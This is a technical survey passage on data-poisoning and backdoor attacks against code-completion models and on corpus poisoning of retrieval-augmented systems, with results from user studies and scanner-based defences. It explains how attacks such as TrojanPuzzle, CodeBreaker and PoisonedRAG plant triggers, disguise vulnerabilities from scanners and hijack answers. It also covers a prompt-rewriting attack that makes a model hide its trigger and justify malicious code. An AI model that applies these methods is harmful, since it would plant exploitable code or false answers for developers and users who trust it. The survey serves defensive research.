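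Tran and colleagues criticise the 2020 attack for lacking stealth because it acted whenever a programmer called an encryption function, but this is true only of the untargeted version. The targeted version already depended on whose code the model was reading. Their work adds a trigger that covers thousands of projects at once and leaves no telltale name in the training examples. It doesn't show that an outsider could plant the same behaviour by contributing files to public repositories, because they controlled all of the fine-tuning.

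### Whether programmers accept the suggestion

All these percentages describe what a model suggests, but insecure code does harm only if a programmer keeps it. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a survey and a laboratory experiment to study whether programmers do.

The 238 people in the survey were mostly computer science students, though most had done paid programming work. Half said they trusted completion tools often or always, but only 12.2% said the same of tools that generate code from an English description. The researchers also showed them a snippet with faulty AES encryption, and 18.5% found the fault. A follow-up e-mail asked whether they knew of poisoning attacks on such tools, and 91.9% of those who replied did not.

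The researchers recruited 30 professional developers from three companies. The developers had ten years of programming experience on average, and twelve worked mainly in security. Ten developers got a completion tool, ten got a tool that wrote whole pieces of code on request, and ten worked without an assistant. Both tools worked inside a normal code editor and used the same poisoned model, CodeGen with 6.1 billion weights. The triggers were terms that anyone doing the tasks would likely use. All participants could search the web, but the researchers did not tell them that the study was about security or that the tools were poisoned.

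The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up the internet address of a domain. They could make two mistakes in the encryption task, using ECB mode and writing a fixed key into the program. The one possible mistake in the database task was SQL injection, and in the domain task it was command injection, in which an outsider's input becomes part of an instruction to the operating system. The table shows how many developers submitted each mistake and, in brackets, how many of them had taken it from a poisoned suggestion. One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task.

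| Mistake in the submitted code | Completion tool | Generation tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |

Every developer who used the generation tool accepted at least one poisoned suggestion, as did seven of the ten who used the completion tool. The difference seems to come from where people got their first draft. Those with the generation tool asked it for code, checked that the result ran and often submitted it unchanged. Those with the completion tool usually began with a web search. The tool made no suggestions when they pasted in an example, and they ignored its suggestions when they typed one out because they already knew what they wanted. One developer with the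 completion tool first chose CBC but accepted ECB while trying to fix an unrelated error.

The developers without a tool weren't more careful. Four of them found the same web page, which happened to use a safe mode, and most avoided command injection only because the function they called is safe by default. With SQL, nine out of ten made the mistake out of habit, so the poisoned tool replaced the developers' own mistake with the attacker's and left the number of vulnerable programs unchanged. An acceptance rate of 90% is therefore weak evidence of the harm an attack does unless it is reported alongside the rate of vulnerable programs among people who had no poisoned tool.

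### What groups of ten can show

The difference for ECB is hard to explain by chance, even with groups this small. If the generation tool had no effect, a difference at least as large as 8 of 10 against 1 of 9 would occur about 0.5% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small groups. The same test gives 7% for command injection, which is suggestive at best. For the completion tool, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 3 of 10 against 1 of 9 more than half the time. The size of the ECB effect is also uncertain, because 8 acceptances out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

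Oh and colleagues report a stronger statistical result, with a p-value below 0.0005 for the differences between the groups. Their test pools the tasks, comparing 34 vulnerable results out of 40 for the generation tool with 24 out of 40 for the completion tool and 16 out of 38 for no tool. This treats one developer's four results as if they came from four people. Someone careless about keys is probably careless about modes too, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

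They also found that security specialists did no better than the others. With the completion tool, three of the four specialists accepted ECB and none of the six other developers did. These groups are far too small to support a general rule, and the researchers advise caution because some of the specialists knew little about cryptography.

A bigger limitation is that no participant used an unpoisoned assistant. Unpoisoned models also sometimes suggest insecure code, so the study can't separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of having a tool that supplies a first draft. The submitted code also wasn't reviewed by colleagues or checked by a security scanner, as it might be at a company.

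### Studies of how developers check generated code since then

Newer studies partly fill in the missing comparison. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, gave 159 developers, mostly freelancers, a web-programming task that involved passwords and user accounts. The developers used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The security of their code did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers chose a sample size that gave an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small one. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professionals write one program with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them produce working code but did not significantly improve its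 security. Studies of older assistants had disagreed on this point, and one found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code.

If an unpoisoned assistant makes little difference on average, much of the gap for ECB in the 2023 experiment probably came from the poison, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ. The newer studies also suggest why developers would miss poisoned suggestions. Mousavi and colleagues told participants that their code would be evaluated for security, but only two mentioned security when asking Copilot for help. Many participants believed that their insecure programs were secure. The interviews in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) indicate that engineers who use assistants now tend to think about security when they review code, rather than while writing it as they used to. A single hurried review may therefore be the only chance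 to catch a poisoned suggestion before it ends up in the finished program.

In *Beware EviLLM*, the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiment, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) supplied deliberately vulnerable code without changing ChatGPT's weights. For 8 participants they altered the standing instructions in the ChatGPT account, and for 13 they used a browser extension that swapped the code when the participant copied it. The tasks, done between November 2024 and May 2025, again involved a database and encryption. Seven of the 8 and 10 of the 13 submitted code containing both planted vulnerabilities. Only two people reported anything odd. One submitted vulnerable code anyway, and the other thought the strange text was left over from a previous participant.

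So the readiness to accept bad code did not disappear with better models. However, most of the study's participants were graduate students with security training, and all of them worked with a tampered assistant, so it is unclear how many would have made the same mistakes with an untampered one. It is also risky to apply a laboratory average to any particular company. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in industrial data that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects that had accepted many before.

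There is more agreement that experience and suspicion help programmers avoid insecure code, although the evidence for suspicion is thin. The 2023 experiment found no link between years of programming and resistance to poisoned suggestions, but the much larger study by Jost and colleagues found that experienced programmers wrote significantly more secure code. In the study by Ryu and colleagues, participants who had considered that generated code might be malicious missed fewer vulnerabilities. This correlation was moderate and was one of several that the researchers calculated on 21 people, so it may not replicate.

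Asking a poisoned assistant for secure code does not reliably prevent it from suggesting vulnerable code. When Tran and colleagues began every prompt with an instruction to avoid the vulnerability, their poisoned model wrote vulnerable code just as often as without the instruction. For missing input checks, the rate was 94.9%. One developer in the 2023 experiment did get safer code from the poisoned tool by asking repeatedly, and Mousavi and colleagues found that, with an unpoisoned Copilot, requests aimed at particular security problems fixed some of them. A programmer who asks for secure code and gets a confident answer may also be less inclined to check it.

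## Poisoned code that scanners miss, and the detection of poisoned code models

Programmers seldom notice an insecure suggestion, so it is better to keep the model from learning to make one. The obvious precaution is to run a static analyser over the training files and discard those with known faults. This works against the 2020 attack by Schuster and colleagues, whose poisoned files contain the insecure line as ordinary code. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested this precaution on a version of that attack aimed at web applications, and a single published rule for the scanner Semgrep found every poisoned file.

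The same paper describes two attacks that get past such a filter. Static analysers generally ignore comments and docstrings, the text in which Python programmers explain their code, because these don't affect how a program runs. A language model learns from all the text in a file, so insecure code inside a docstring can still influence it.

In the COVERT attack, the attacker puts the poisoned example into a docstring. The attacker has to include the whole file, because a model trained on only the insecure line there would learn to suggest it only in docstrings. From the surrounding code, the model learns what kind of code the line follows, and it then suggests the line when a programmer writes similar code outside a docstring.

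COVERT leaves the complete insecure line in the training data, where a defender who knows what to look for can find it with a text search. TrojanPuzzle leaves out the most suspicious word. The attacker makes several copies of each example and fills the gap with a different random word in each. The same random word also appears earlier in the copy, at a spot where real programs contain the missing word. The model learns from these copies to fill the gap with whatever word is at the earlier spot, even though no copy contains the complete insecure line. When a programmer's file has the missing word at that spot, the model copies it and completes the insecure line.

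TrojanPuzzle therefore works only on files that contain the missing word. Aghakhani and colleagues chose words that are common in the relevant files. For three of the four faults they studied, between 87.5% and 98% of those files contained the word, but for the fourth, SQL injection, only 37% did.

### What concealment costs the attacker

The researchers attacked two models from CodeGen, an open family released by Salesforce. The models have 350 million and 2.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They fine-tuned the models on 80,000 Python files, 160 of which (0.2%) were poisoned. The four faults were cross-site scripting, SQL injection, path traversal (which lets an outsider fetch files from directories that should be closed) and unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding stored data in a way that can run an outsider's commands).

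For each fault, they took 40 files that were not in the training data, cut each one off just before the security-relevant code and had the model complete it. An attack succeeded on a file if at least one of the first ten suggestions contained the attacker's version of the fault. The table shows averages over the four faults and over models trained for one, two and three passes through the training files.

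| Model and size of the training set | Explicit attack of 2020 | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, 80,000 files | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350 million weights, 160,000 files | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| 2.7 billion weights, 80,000 files | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the attack's success rate, but leaving out a word halved it on the smaller model, probably because a rule about copying a word is harder to learn than a fixed phrase. With 50 suggestions per file instead of ten, the success rate reached 38.54% for TrojanPuzzle and 56.88% for the explicit attack.

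These figures somewhat overstate how well the attacks work. An attack counts as a success if at least one of ten suggestions is bad, though a programmer may only look at the first. The researchers also reported the best result from three settings for how random the suggestions are. The smaller model made some of these mistakes even before it was poisoned. Within ten suggestions, it produced the path traversal fault for 12.5% of files and the SQL fault for 2.5%. Its average over all four faults was just under 4%, which TrojanPuzzle raised about fivefold.

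Doubling the amount of clean data did little to weaken the attacks. This fits the later finding of Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Training for longer on the same files weakened the attacks, which surprised the researchers because image classifiers tend to fit poisoned data more closely over time. For path traversal, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% after two passes through the data to 17.5% after ten. Rare payloads also seem harder to teach. The researchers found the cross-site scripting payload only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload, and all three attacks were less successful with cross-site scripting.

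An attacker would accept TrojanPuzzle's lower success rate only if the defender were likely to search for the complete line. A defender could strip comments and docstrings before training, which would defeat both COVERT and TrojanPuzzle but remove text that helps a model learn what code is for. A defender could also discard near-duplicates, since TrojanPuzzle needs many copies of each example, but the researchers expect that an attacker could make the copies look less alike. In both attacks, the model suggests plain insecure code, so a programmer who scans finished programs can still catch it.

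### Disguising the vulnerability itself

CodeBreaker, the attack that Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, evades both defences that strip comments and those that scan finished programs. The payload stays in working code, but the attacker rewrites it so that scanners no longer recognise the fault. Scanners use rules that look for particular text or a dangerous value, or that trace data from an outside source to a risky function. An attacker can usually write the same operation in a way that no rule covers.

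The attacker has a language model (here GPT-4) rewrite the faulty code repeatedly, and keeps versions that still contain the fault but pass the scanners. The researchers used three scanners during the rewriting and two others afterwards, to check that the disguise also worked on tools it had not been tuned against. A further round of rewriting hides the fault from language models that look for vulnerabilities. The poisoned model learns the disguised code and suggests it to programmers, whose own scanners are likely to miss the fault.

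Such a disguise is designed to evade the detectors that exist when it is made. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, tested newer language models on code disguised by CodeBreaker's method. The samples covered 15 kinds of vulnerability, with 150 meant to evade scanners and 150 meant to evade GPT-4 as well. The table shows how many of the vulnerabilities each model found, first when asked to list any in the code and then when asked about the specific one.

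| Detector | Disguised from scanners: open question / specific question | Disguised from GPT-4: open question / specific question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.00% / 67.33% | 12.00% / 22.67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.67% / 100% | 94.67% / 98.00% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.33% / 99.33% | 88.67% / 100% |

The improvement is large, but every sample in this test was vulnerable, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore doesn't show how often the newer models flag harmless code, which a developer needs to know before using them to filter millions of training files. The researchers also got GPT-5 to write vulnerable code that GPT-5 itself failed to detect, so the method behind the disguise still works. Detectors improve while the disguise in an old file stays the same, so a developer who keeps the training files has a better chance of finding the poisoned ones later.

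### Attacks that leave no training files to inspect

Filtering does not help someone who downloads a finished model. Poison with Style, the attack triggered by code layout, exploits this. Because it poisons the model itself, its attacker needs more access than the attackers in COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, who only contribute files to someone else's training set.

With that access, the attacker gets a much more reliable backdoor. When the planted fault was a missing input check (CWE-20 in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses), the backdoor worked on 90.9% of relevant real files. Tran and colleagues also planted the same fault with a fixed phrase as the trigger instead of the layout. The phrase did equally well on those files, but on a random selection of real files it worked in only 7.2% of cases, against 46.8% for the layout. The researchers think the layout works better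 because it runs through the entire file.

The layout trigger also resists defences that act on the model. BEEAR relies on a trigger shifting the model's internal numbers in a recognisable way, and trains the model to behave safely despite the shift. On a poisoned model with 7 billion weights, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 97.6% to 93.4% for missing input checks and from 72.4% to 57.8% for SQL injection. The trigger changes only a file's formatting, and the model's internal numbers are much alike with and without it. Another defence, SVEN, steers a model towards secure code with a specially trained prompt. The attack succeeded less often under SVEN, but mainly because the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%.

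Scanning the generated code looks more promising than these results suggest. Tran and colleagues report that the attack withstands the scanner CodeShield, but they used a different scanner, CodeQL, to decide whether a completion was vulnerable. Every success they counted is therefore a fault that CodeQL found. A company that runs CodeQL with the same rules on its finished programs would catch the faults behind the 90.9%, unless the attacker also disguised them.

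*AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) obtains similar behaviour without any training. The attacker rewrites the user's prompt, either by running a service that offers to improve prompts or by intercepting the user's connection. The rewritten prompt contains a trigger, worked examples of the malicious behaviour and an instruction not to mention the trigger. This is closer to prompt injection than to poisoning, because the attacker changes neither the weights nor a store that the model reads, although the researchers call it a backdoor.

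They tested six recent reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer), including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one version of the attack, the generated program installs a malicious package that gives the attacker control of the computer. The highest average success rate was 99.34%. The researchers also tested the attack against three defences in 18 settings, and it evaded the defence in 14. One variant makes the model justify the malicious code with an innocent explanation, so a programmer can't rely on the written reasoning to judge whether the code is safe.

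There is little evidence that people miss the attack. Two developers examined five samples from each of seven categories, so the claim that the attack stayed hidden in up to 80% of settings may rest on very few judgments. The threat is also narrower than the success rates suggest, because someone who can intercept a user's connection may be able to change the returned code directly. The dishonest prompt service is a more interesting case because it never handles the model's answer and so can't change the code itself.

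### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a code model usually doesn't have the training data or know what the trigger might be. CodeScan, the detector that Yan and colleagues published in 2026, only needs to send the model prompts and read its completions, so it also works on models behind a commercial service. It can detect poisoning because a poisoned model tends to complete the insecure passage it has learned when given the beginning, even without the trigger. The defender doesn't know how the passage begins, so CodeScan tries the tokens of a vocabulary one by one as possible beginnings.

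1. The defender chooses a type of vulnerability and collects 20 ordinary unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to the end of each program and has the model continue.
3. It compares the 20 continuations line by line. It replaces names and values with placeholders, so two lines that differ only in the name of a variable count as the same.
4. If many continuations share a structure, a language model (GPT-5 mini in the main tests) checks the shared code for the chosen vulnerability. If it finds the vulnerability, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

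At each line, CodeScan sorts the continuations into groups with the same structure. It follows the largest group if that group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. If there is no such group, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the continuations are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. With K groups, H is at most log₂ K, which it reaches when all groups are the same size. If H exceeds 85% of that maximum, CodeScan stops and keeps only the lines that the continuations had in common. Otherwise it follows the two largest groups. If 20 continuations fall into groups of 12, 4, 2 and 2, the largest is three times the size of the next, so CodeScan follows it. With groups of 8, 7, 3 and 2, no group is clearly the largest, and H is 1.80 out of a possible 2, or 90%, so CodeScan stops.

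The check in step 4 is necessary because clean models also repeat themselves. For example, a code model will often list the twelve months after the word "month", whatever the program is about. BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language, treats this kind of repetition as a sign of poisoning. It also misses poisoned code when the wording varies but the structure stays the same.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion weights and came from the CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families, with 84 poisoned and 27 clean. The other six were larger poisoned models. The attacks were the explicit attack, COVERT, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, and the planted faults were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and a service left open to every network. The table covers the 111 smaller models, with counts calculated from the rates in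 the paper. A poisoned model counts as solved only if the method also recovered the planted fault.

| Method | Poisoned models solved | Clean models flagged | Average time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 of 84 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |
| Language model check alone, without comparing structure | 77 of 84 | 3 of 27 | 176 minutes |
| BAIT | 8 of 84 | 19 of 27 | 272 minutes |
| BAIT with the language model check | 18 of 84 | 0 of 27 | 319 minutes |

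CodeScan also flagged the remaining three poisoned models, but recovered the wrong code for them. Comparing structures improves speed more than accuracy, since the language model alone is nearly as accurate but takes three times as long.

CodeScan's main weakness is its false-positive rate of 7.4%. That rate was measured on only 27 models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. At 7.4%, a user who scanned 1,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, would get about 73 false alarms and 10 correct ones, assuming CodeScan caught every poisoned model. Each scan also covers only one type of vulnerability. If scans for ten types each had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, more than half of all clean models would trigger at least one. A flag is therefore a reason to inspect the recovered code, which CodeScan provides.

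The researchers also tested attackers who know about the scanner and might use just enough poison for the attack to work but too little for the scanner to detect. They varied the poisoned share of CodeLlama's training data from about 0.2% to 5%, with cross-site scripting as the fault, and found no level at which the attack worked well and escaped detection. CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack was still unreliable. It also found a payload that GPT-5 had disguised so that GPT-5 itself would not detect it. In another test, the researchers planted three differently written versions of the same fault in one model. CodeScan found two, which was enough to flag the model. Spreading the poison over several versions also weakened the attack, and the version CodeScan missed rarely appeared among the model's suggestions. These tests are a good start, but the published ones mostly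 cover one model family and one fault.

CodeScan requires the defender to name the vulnerability in advance, so it can't find harmful behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over those of its rivals. The code would be secure, so no vulnerability check would flag it. Poison with Style might also be difficult for CodeScan to detect, because a missing input check can occur in functions of many different shapes, and these may have no common structure to find. Yan and colleagues don't list Poison with Style among the four attacks in their main tests.

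If a scan finds poison, the user can discard the model or try to repair it. Aghakhani and colleagues tested fine-pruning against their path traversal attacks. After ten rounds of retraining on 10,000 clean files, the success rate fell from 80% to 55% for the explicit attack and from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle. When ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned, the first three rounds gave no protection. A user who repairs a model with code from public repositories can hardly rule out ten poisoned files, so replacing the model is usually safer.

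### Weakening the trigger while the model writes

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, try to make a model usable even if it is poisoned, without checking whether it is. The method is for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe computer chips. A fault in a finished chip is very expensive or impossible to correct, so it makes sense to intervene before the model writes the faulty code.

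The method assumes that attackers put their triggers in parts of a request that don't affect what the circuit does, such as a wish for tidy code. A trigger that changed the circuit's function might make the engineer's tests fail and reveal the problem. A small language model therefore extracts the functional requirements from the request. The code model then scores every possible next token twice, once from the full request and once from the extracted requirements. The method uses roughly the scores from the full request if the two sets are similar, and relies on the extracted requirements if they differ a lot.

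Let F be the list of scores from the full request, E the list from the extracted requirements and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The difference between the lists is

D = √( (1/V) Σ (Fᵢ − Eᵢ)² )

and the scores that the method uses are

E + e^(−βD) × (F − E)

The researchers set β to 1.5. If D is 0.1, the method keeps 86% of the difference between the two lists, so a harmless request about style still has its effect. If D is 2, it keeps only 5%.

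They tested the method on versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion weights. The triggers were a rare token, an innocent-looking sentence and a single adjective, and the payload was a hidden circuit element that leaks data. The average success rate of the attacks fell from about 89% to 2.16% on a benchmark of 156 tasks, and from about 93% to 1.39% on another with 56 tasks. For the smaller benchmark, the paper also gives 2.57% at the standard value of β, and the lower figure seems to come from a stricter setting for CodeLlama. When GPT-5 paraphrased the requests instead, 23.93% of attacks still succeeded on the larger benchmark.

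The method doesn't flag anything, so it has no false-positive rate. The comparable risk is that it could produce worse code for users whose requests contain no trigger. Yang and colleagues found that the models solved about as many tasks with the defence as without it, and CodeLlama solved more. However, they measured this on requests that contained triggers, so the effect on ordinary requests remains uncertain. Two engineers checked the extraction step on 100 requests and judged 80 extractions complete, 17 partly correct and 3 failures. The method also needs the model's scores for every token, so it suits models that a company runs itself better than commercial services, many of which don't reveal those scores.

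Yang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, but they acknowledge that a trigger phrased as a functional requirement, such as a request for an extra output, might survive the extraction. They also tested ignoring the request altogether and working only from the list of the circuit's inputs and outputs. This stopped every attack, but Qwen2.5-Coder then solved 17.10% of the tasks instead of 45.94%.

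They also offer a proof that no trigger outside the functional requirements can shift the scores by more than 1/(βe), or about 0.25 for β = 1.5. The proof assumes that D is about as large as the shift the attacker causes, but D is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of only one token out of 32,000 by 10, D would be 10/√32,000, or 0.056, and the method would keep 92% of the shift. The triggers in the experiments presumably change many scores at once, since the defence stops them. The proven limit would not apply to an attacker who could train a narrower effect into the model.

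### Insecure habits that nobody planted

All these methods look for behaviour that seems wrong, but clean models also learn to write faulty code from ordinary examples. Some of these faults depend on features of the input that are unrelated to security. If such a feature reliably leads a clean model to write a particular fault, security researchers say the model has a natural backdoor, which works like a planted one.

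Tests by Tran and colleagues show a mild version of this dependence in the Qwen2.5-Coder model before any poisoning. On their generated test files, the model wrote code with a path traversal fault in 29.3% of cases when the files were unformatted and in 15.7% when they were in the style that later served as the trigger. For SQL injection, the figures were 19.1% and 10.4%. The later trigger style was thus associated with safer code, but the effect is far too weak to count as a backdoor. The two sets of files may also have differed in more than their layout.

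This matters for detection because CodeScan looks for insecure code that a model produces consistently, and such code can come from an attacker or from thousands of careless programmers. Yan and colleagues attribute the scanner's errors mainly to the language model that checks for vulnerabilities, which sometimes mistakes harmless or incomplete code for a fault. But even a perfect check would flag a clean model that consistently produces insecure code. A user deciding whether to trust the model's suggestions can treat the two cases alike, but anyone who wants to accuse the publisher of sabotage has to distinguish them.

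To tell them apart, an investigator can run the same prompts through the model the suspect was made from. For missing input checks, the original Qwen2.5-Coder wrote vulnerable code for only 3.4% of the relevant files, with or without the trigger style. The poisoned version therefore stands out clearly on files in that style. On other files its rate was 5.8%, and an investigator with a few dozen test files would probably miss the difference.

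## Poisoned documents in a retrieval corpus

In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants texts in the collection that a RAG system searches. PoisonedRAG (Zou et al., 2024) describes two conditions that a planted text must meet to change an answer.

1. Retrieval condition: the text is among the k texts that the retriever passes on for the target question.
2. Generation condition: the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the text as its only context.

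They derived both from one optimisation problem. The attacker picks M target questions and a wrong answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ, then looks for the set of planted texts Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the clean collection, and D ∪ Γ is the same collection with the planted texts added. Γ contains N texts per question. E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts the retriever selects for question i, and LLM(…) is the answer the model gives after reading them. 𝟙 equals 1 if that answer matches the attacker's answer, Rᵢ, and 0 otherwise, so the expression gives the attack success rate. The first condition comes from E, because the model reads only the top k texts. The second comes from the comparison with Rᵢ.

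A black-box attacker can't calculate this expression because doing so requires the victim's collection, retriever and model. The two conditions are easier to work with because the attacker can test the second on any language model. Meeting both doesn't guarantee success, since the poisoned text usually shares the context with other texts that may contradict it.

### An earlier attack that met only the first condition

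Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to create a few passages that a search system would return for as many questions as possible, including questions the attacker had never seen. They grouped sample questions with similar embeddings and made one 50-token passage for each group. Each passage began as a random text from the collection. A program then swapped its tokens over 5,000 steps, looking for replacements that raised the passage's average similarity to the group's questions. The attack requires white-box access to the retriever and, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out, a complete training set of questions.

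A single poisoned passage reached the retriever Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of the test questions from Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a collection of Wikipedia texts. With 50 passages, the figure was 99.4%. When the researchers put the same 50 passages into a collection of financial texts, they reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. Retrievers trained on pairs of questions and matching passages were less vulnerable. For one of them, DPR, 50 passages reached the top 20 for 18.8% of questions, though 500 passages did so for at least half of the questions on every retriever. Passages tuned to one retriever rarely worked on another.

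The finished passages are mostly jumbled words, so they contain no false claim for a language model to repeat. When Zou and colleagues planted such passages in a RAG system, the passages filled almost the entire context, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions. Zhong and colleagues did try starting each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan, and ten of these passages reached the top 20 results for 59.6% of questions. A person reading the search results would see the slogan, but it wouldn't answer their question.

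### Splitting the text in two

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. A passage that argues well for a false answer may share too few words with the question to score highly. PoisonedRAG resolves this by building each text P from two parts:

P = S ⊕ I

The sign ⊕ means that one part follows the other. S gets the text retrieved, and I contains the false answer.

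The attacker first has a language model write I, a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer, then checks whether a model reading only this passage gives that answer. If it doesn't, the attacker generates another. In the experiments, the attacker needed fewer than three attempts on average.

In the black-box version, S is simply the question. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever but can expect a text that opens with the question to score well on almost any of them. (It is also an obvious thing for a defender to look for, which complicates tests of defences.) A white-box attacker can do the calculation instead and choose the S that maximises

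Sim(f(Q), g(S ⊕ I))

where f and g are the retriever's encoders for questions and texts. The attacker begins with the question and swaps tokens much as Zhong and colleagues did, which takes about 26 seconds per text.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Suppose a collection of 2,681,468 texts, the size of the Natural Questions corpus, includes a few about an imaginary lighthouse that opened in 1913. A user asks when it opened, and an attacker wants the system to answer 1931. The system retrieves the five highest-scoring texts. The five best clean texts score 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77 (invented but plausible values), and the first gives the correct year.

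A planted text that only repeats the question would score 1.00 and rank first, but it contains no year. A short passage that gives the year as 1931 might score 0.74, just too low to be passed to the model. With the question added in front, the same passage might score 0.90. The attacker writes five such texts in different words, and they score 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. They take all five places, and the text with the correct year drops to sixth.

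The planted texts make up about 0.0002% of the collection but all of the text the system retrieves for the model. If the system retrieved ten texts, five of them would be clean.

### Results on the models of 2023

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public sets, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. The document collections for the first two sets came from Wikipedia, and the third came from web pages. They planted five texts per question, retrieved five documents for each, and tried eight models, all now outdated, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. The table gives the black-box results. The last three columns are for PaLM 2 and compare the complete planted text with each of its parts.

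| Question set | Texts in the collection | Success across eight models | Complete text | Question part only | False passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 91% | 2% | 57% |

The question part is useless by itself, although the retriever fetched it every time. How much it adds to the false passages depends on the question set. On HotpotQA, the passages resembled the questions closely enough to be retrieved without it, but on MS-MARCO, passages without it filled only about a third of the context.

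White-box access to the retriever got more of the planted texts retrieved on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, but it did not raise the attack's success rate against PaLM 2. That rate stayed the same on Natural Questions, fell by one percentage point on MS-MARCO and fell from 99% to 94% on HotpotQA. Zou and colleagues suspect that the swapped tokens obscure the text's meaning, and that a readable question in front of the passage also makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer.

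The success rates slightly overstate the attack's effect, for two reasons. First, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When they read GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the rate fell from 97% to 92%. Some of the planted passages had set their false claim in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 repeated this and then gave the real answer. Second, the system with PaLM 2 answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly without any attack, so as few as 67 of the 97 successful attacks may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

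The attack had almost no side effects that might alert the owner. On 1,000 other questions, the retriever fetched a black-box text for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. The attack also worked on a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million texts, with success rates between 94% and 100%. Self-RAG and CRAG, two RAG designs that try to judge the quality of what they retrieve, lowered the black-box success rate to between 73% and 87%. An agent that could search the collection several times before answering gave the planted answer to between 52% and 72% of questions. *Architecture Matters* (2026) overlooks this test when it claims that nobody had yet tried poisoning on agentic systems.

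### Changing k and the number of planted texts

In the black-box results, the success rate rises with the number of planted texts until there are enough to fill the context, then levels off. Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five retrieved texts were planted to separate this effect from the retriever's choices.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
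| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

One planted text in five was enough for the attack to succeed about half the time, probably because most of the clean texts next to it didn't contain the answer. If the model simply followed the majority, one or two planted texts would achieve little. The lack of answers in the clean texts is also why attacks with a single document are feasible.

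Retrieving more texts can either weaken the attack or help it. In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, the attack weakened slowly once k, the number of retrieved texts, exceeded the number of planted texts. With k = 50, when planted texts made up only a tenth of the context, it still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, found that a larger k can help the attacker. They tested 432 combinations of settings, with one planted document per question in each poisoned collection. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance that a planted text would reach the model by about 9 percentage points.

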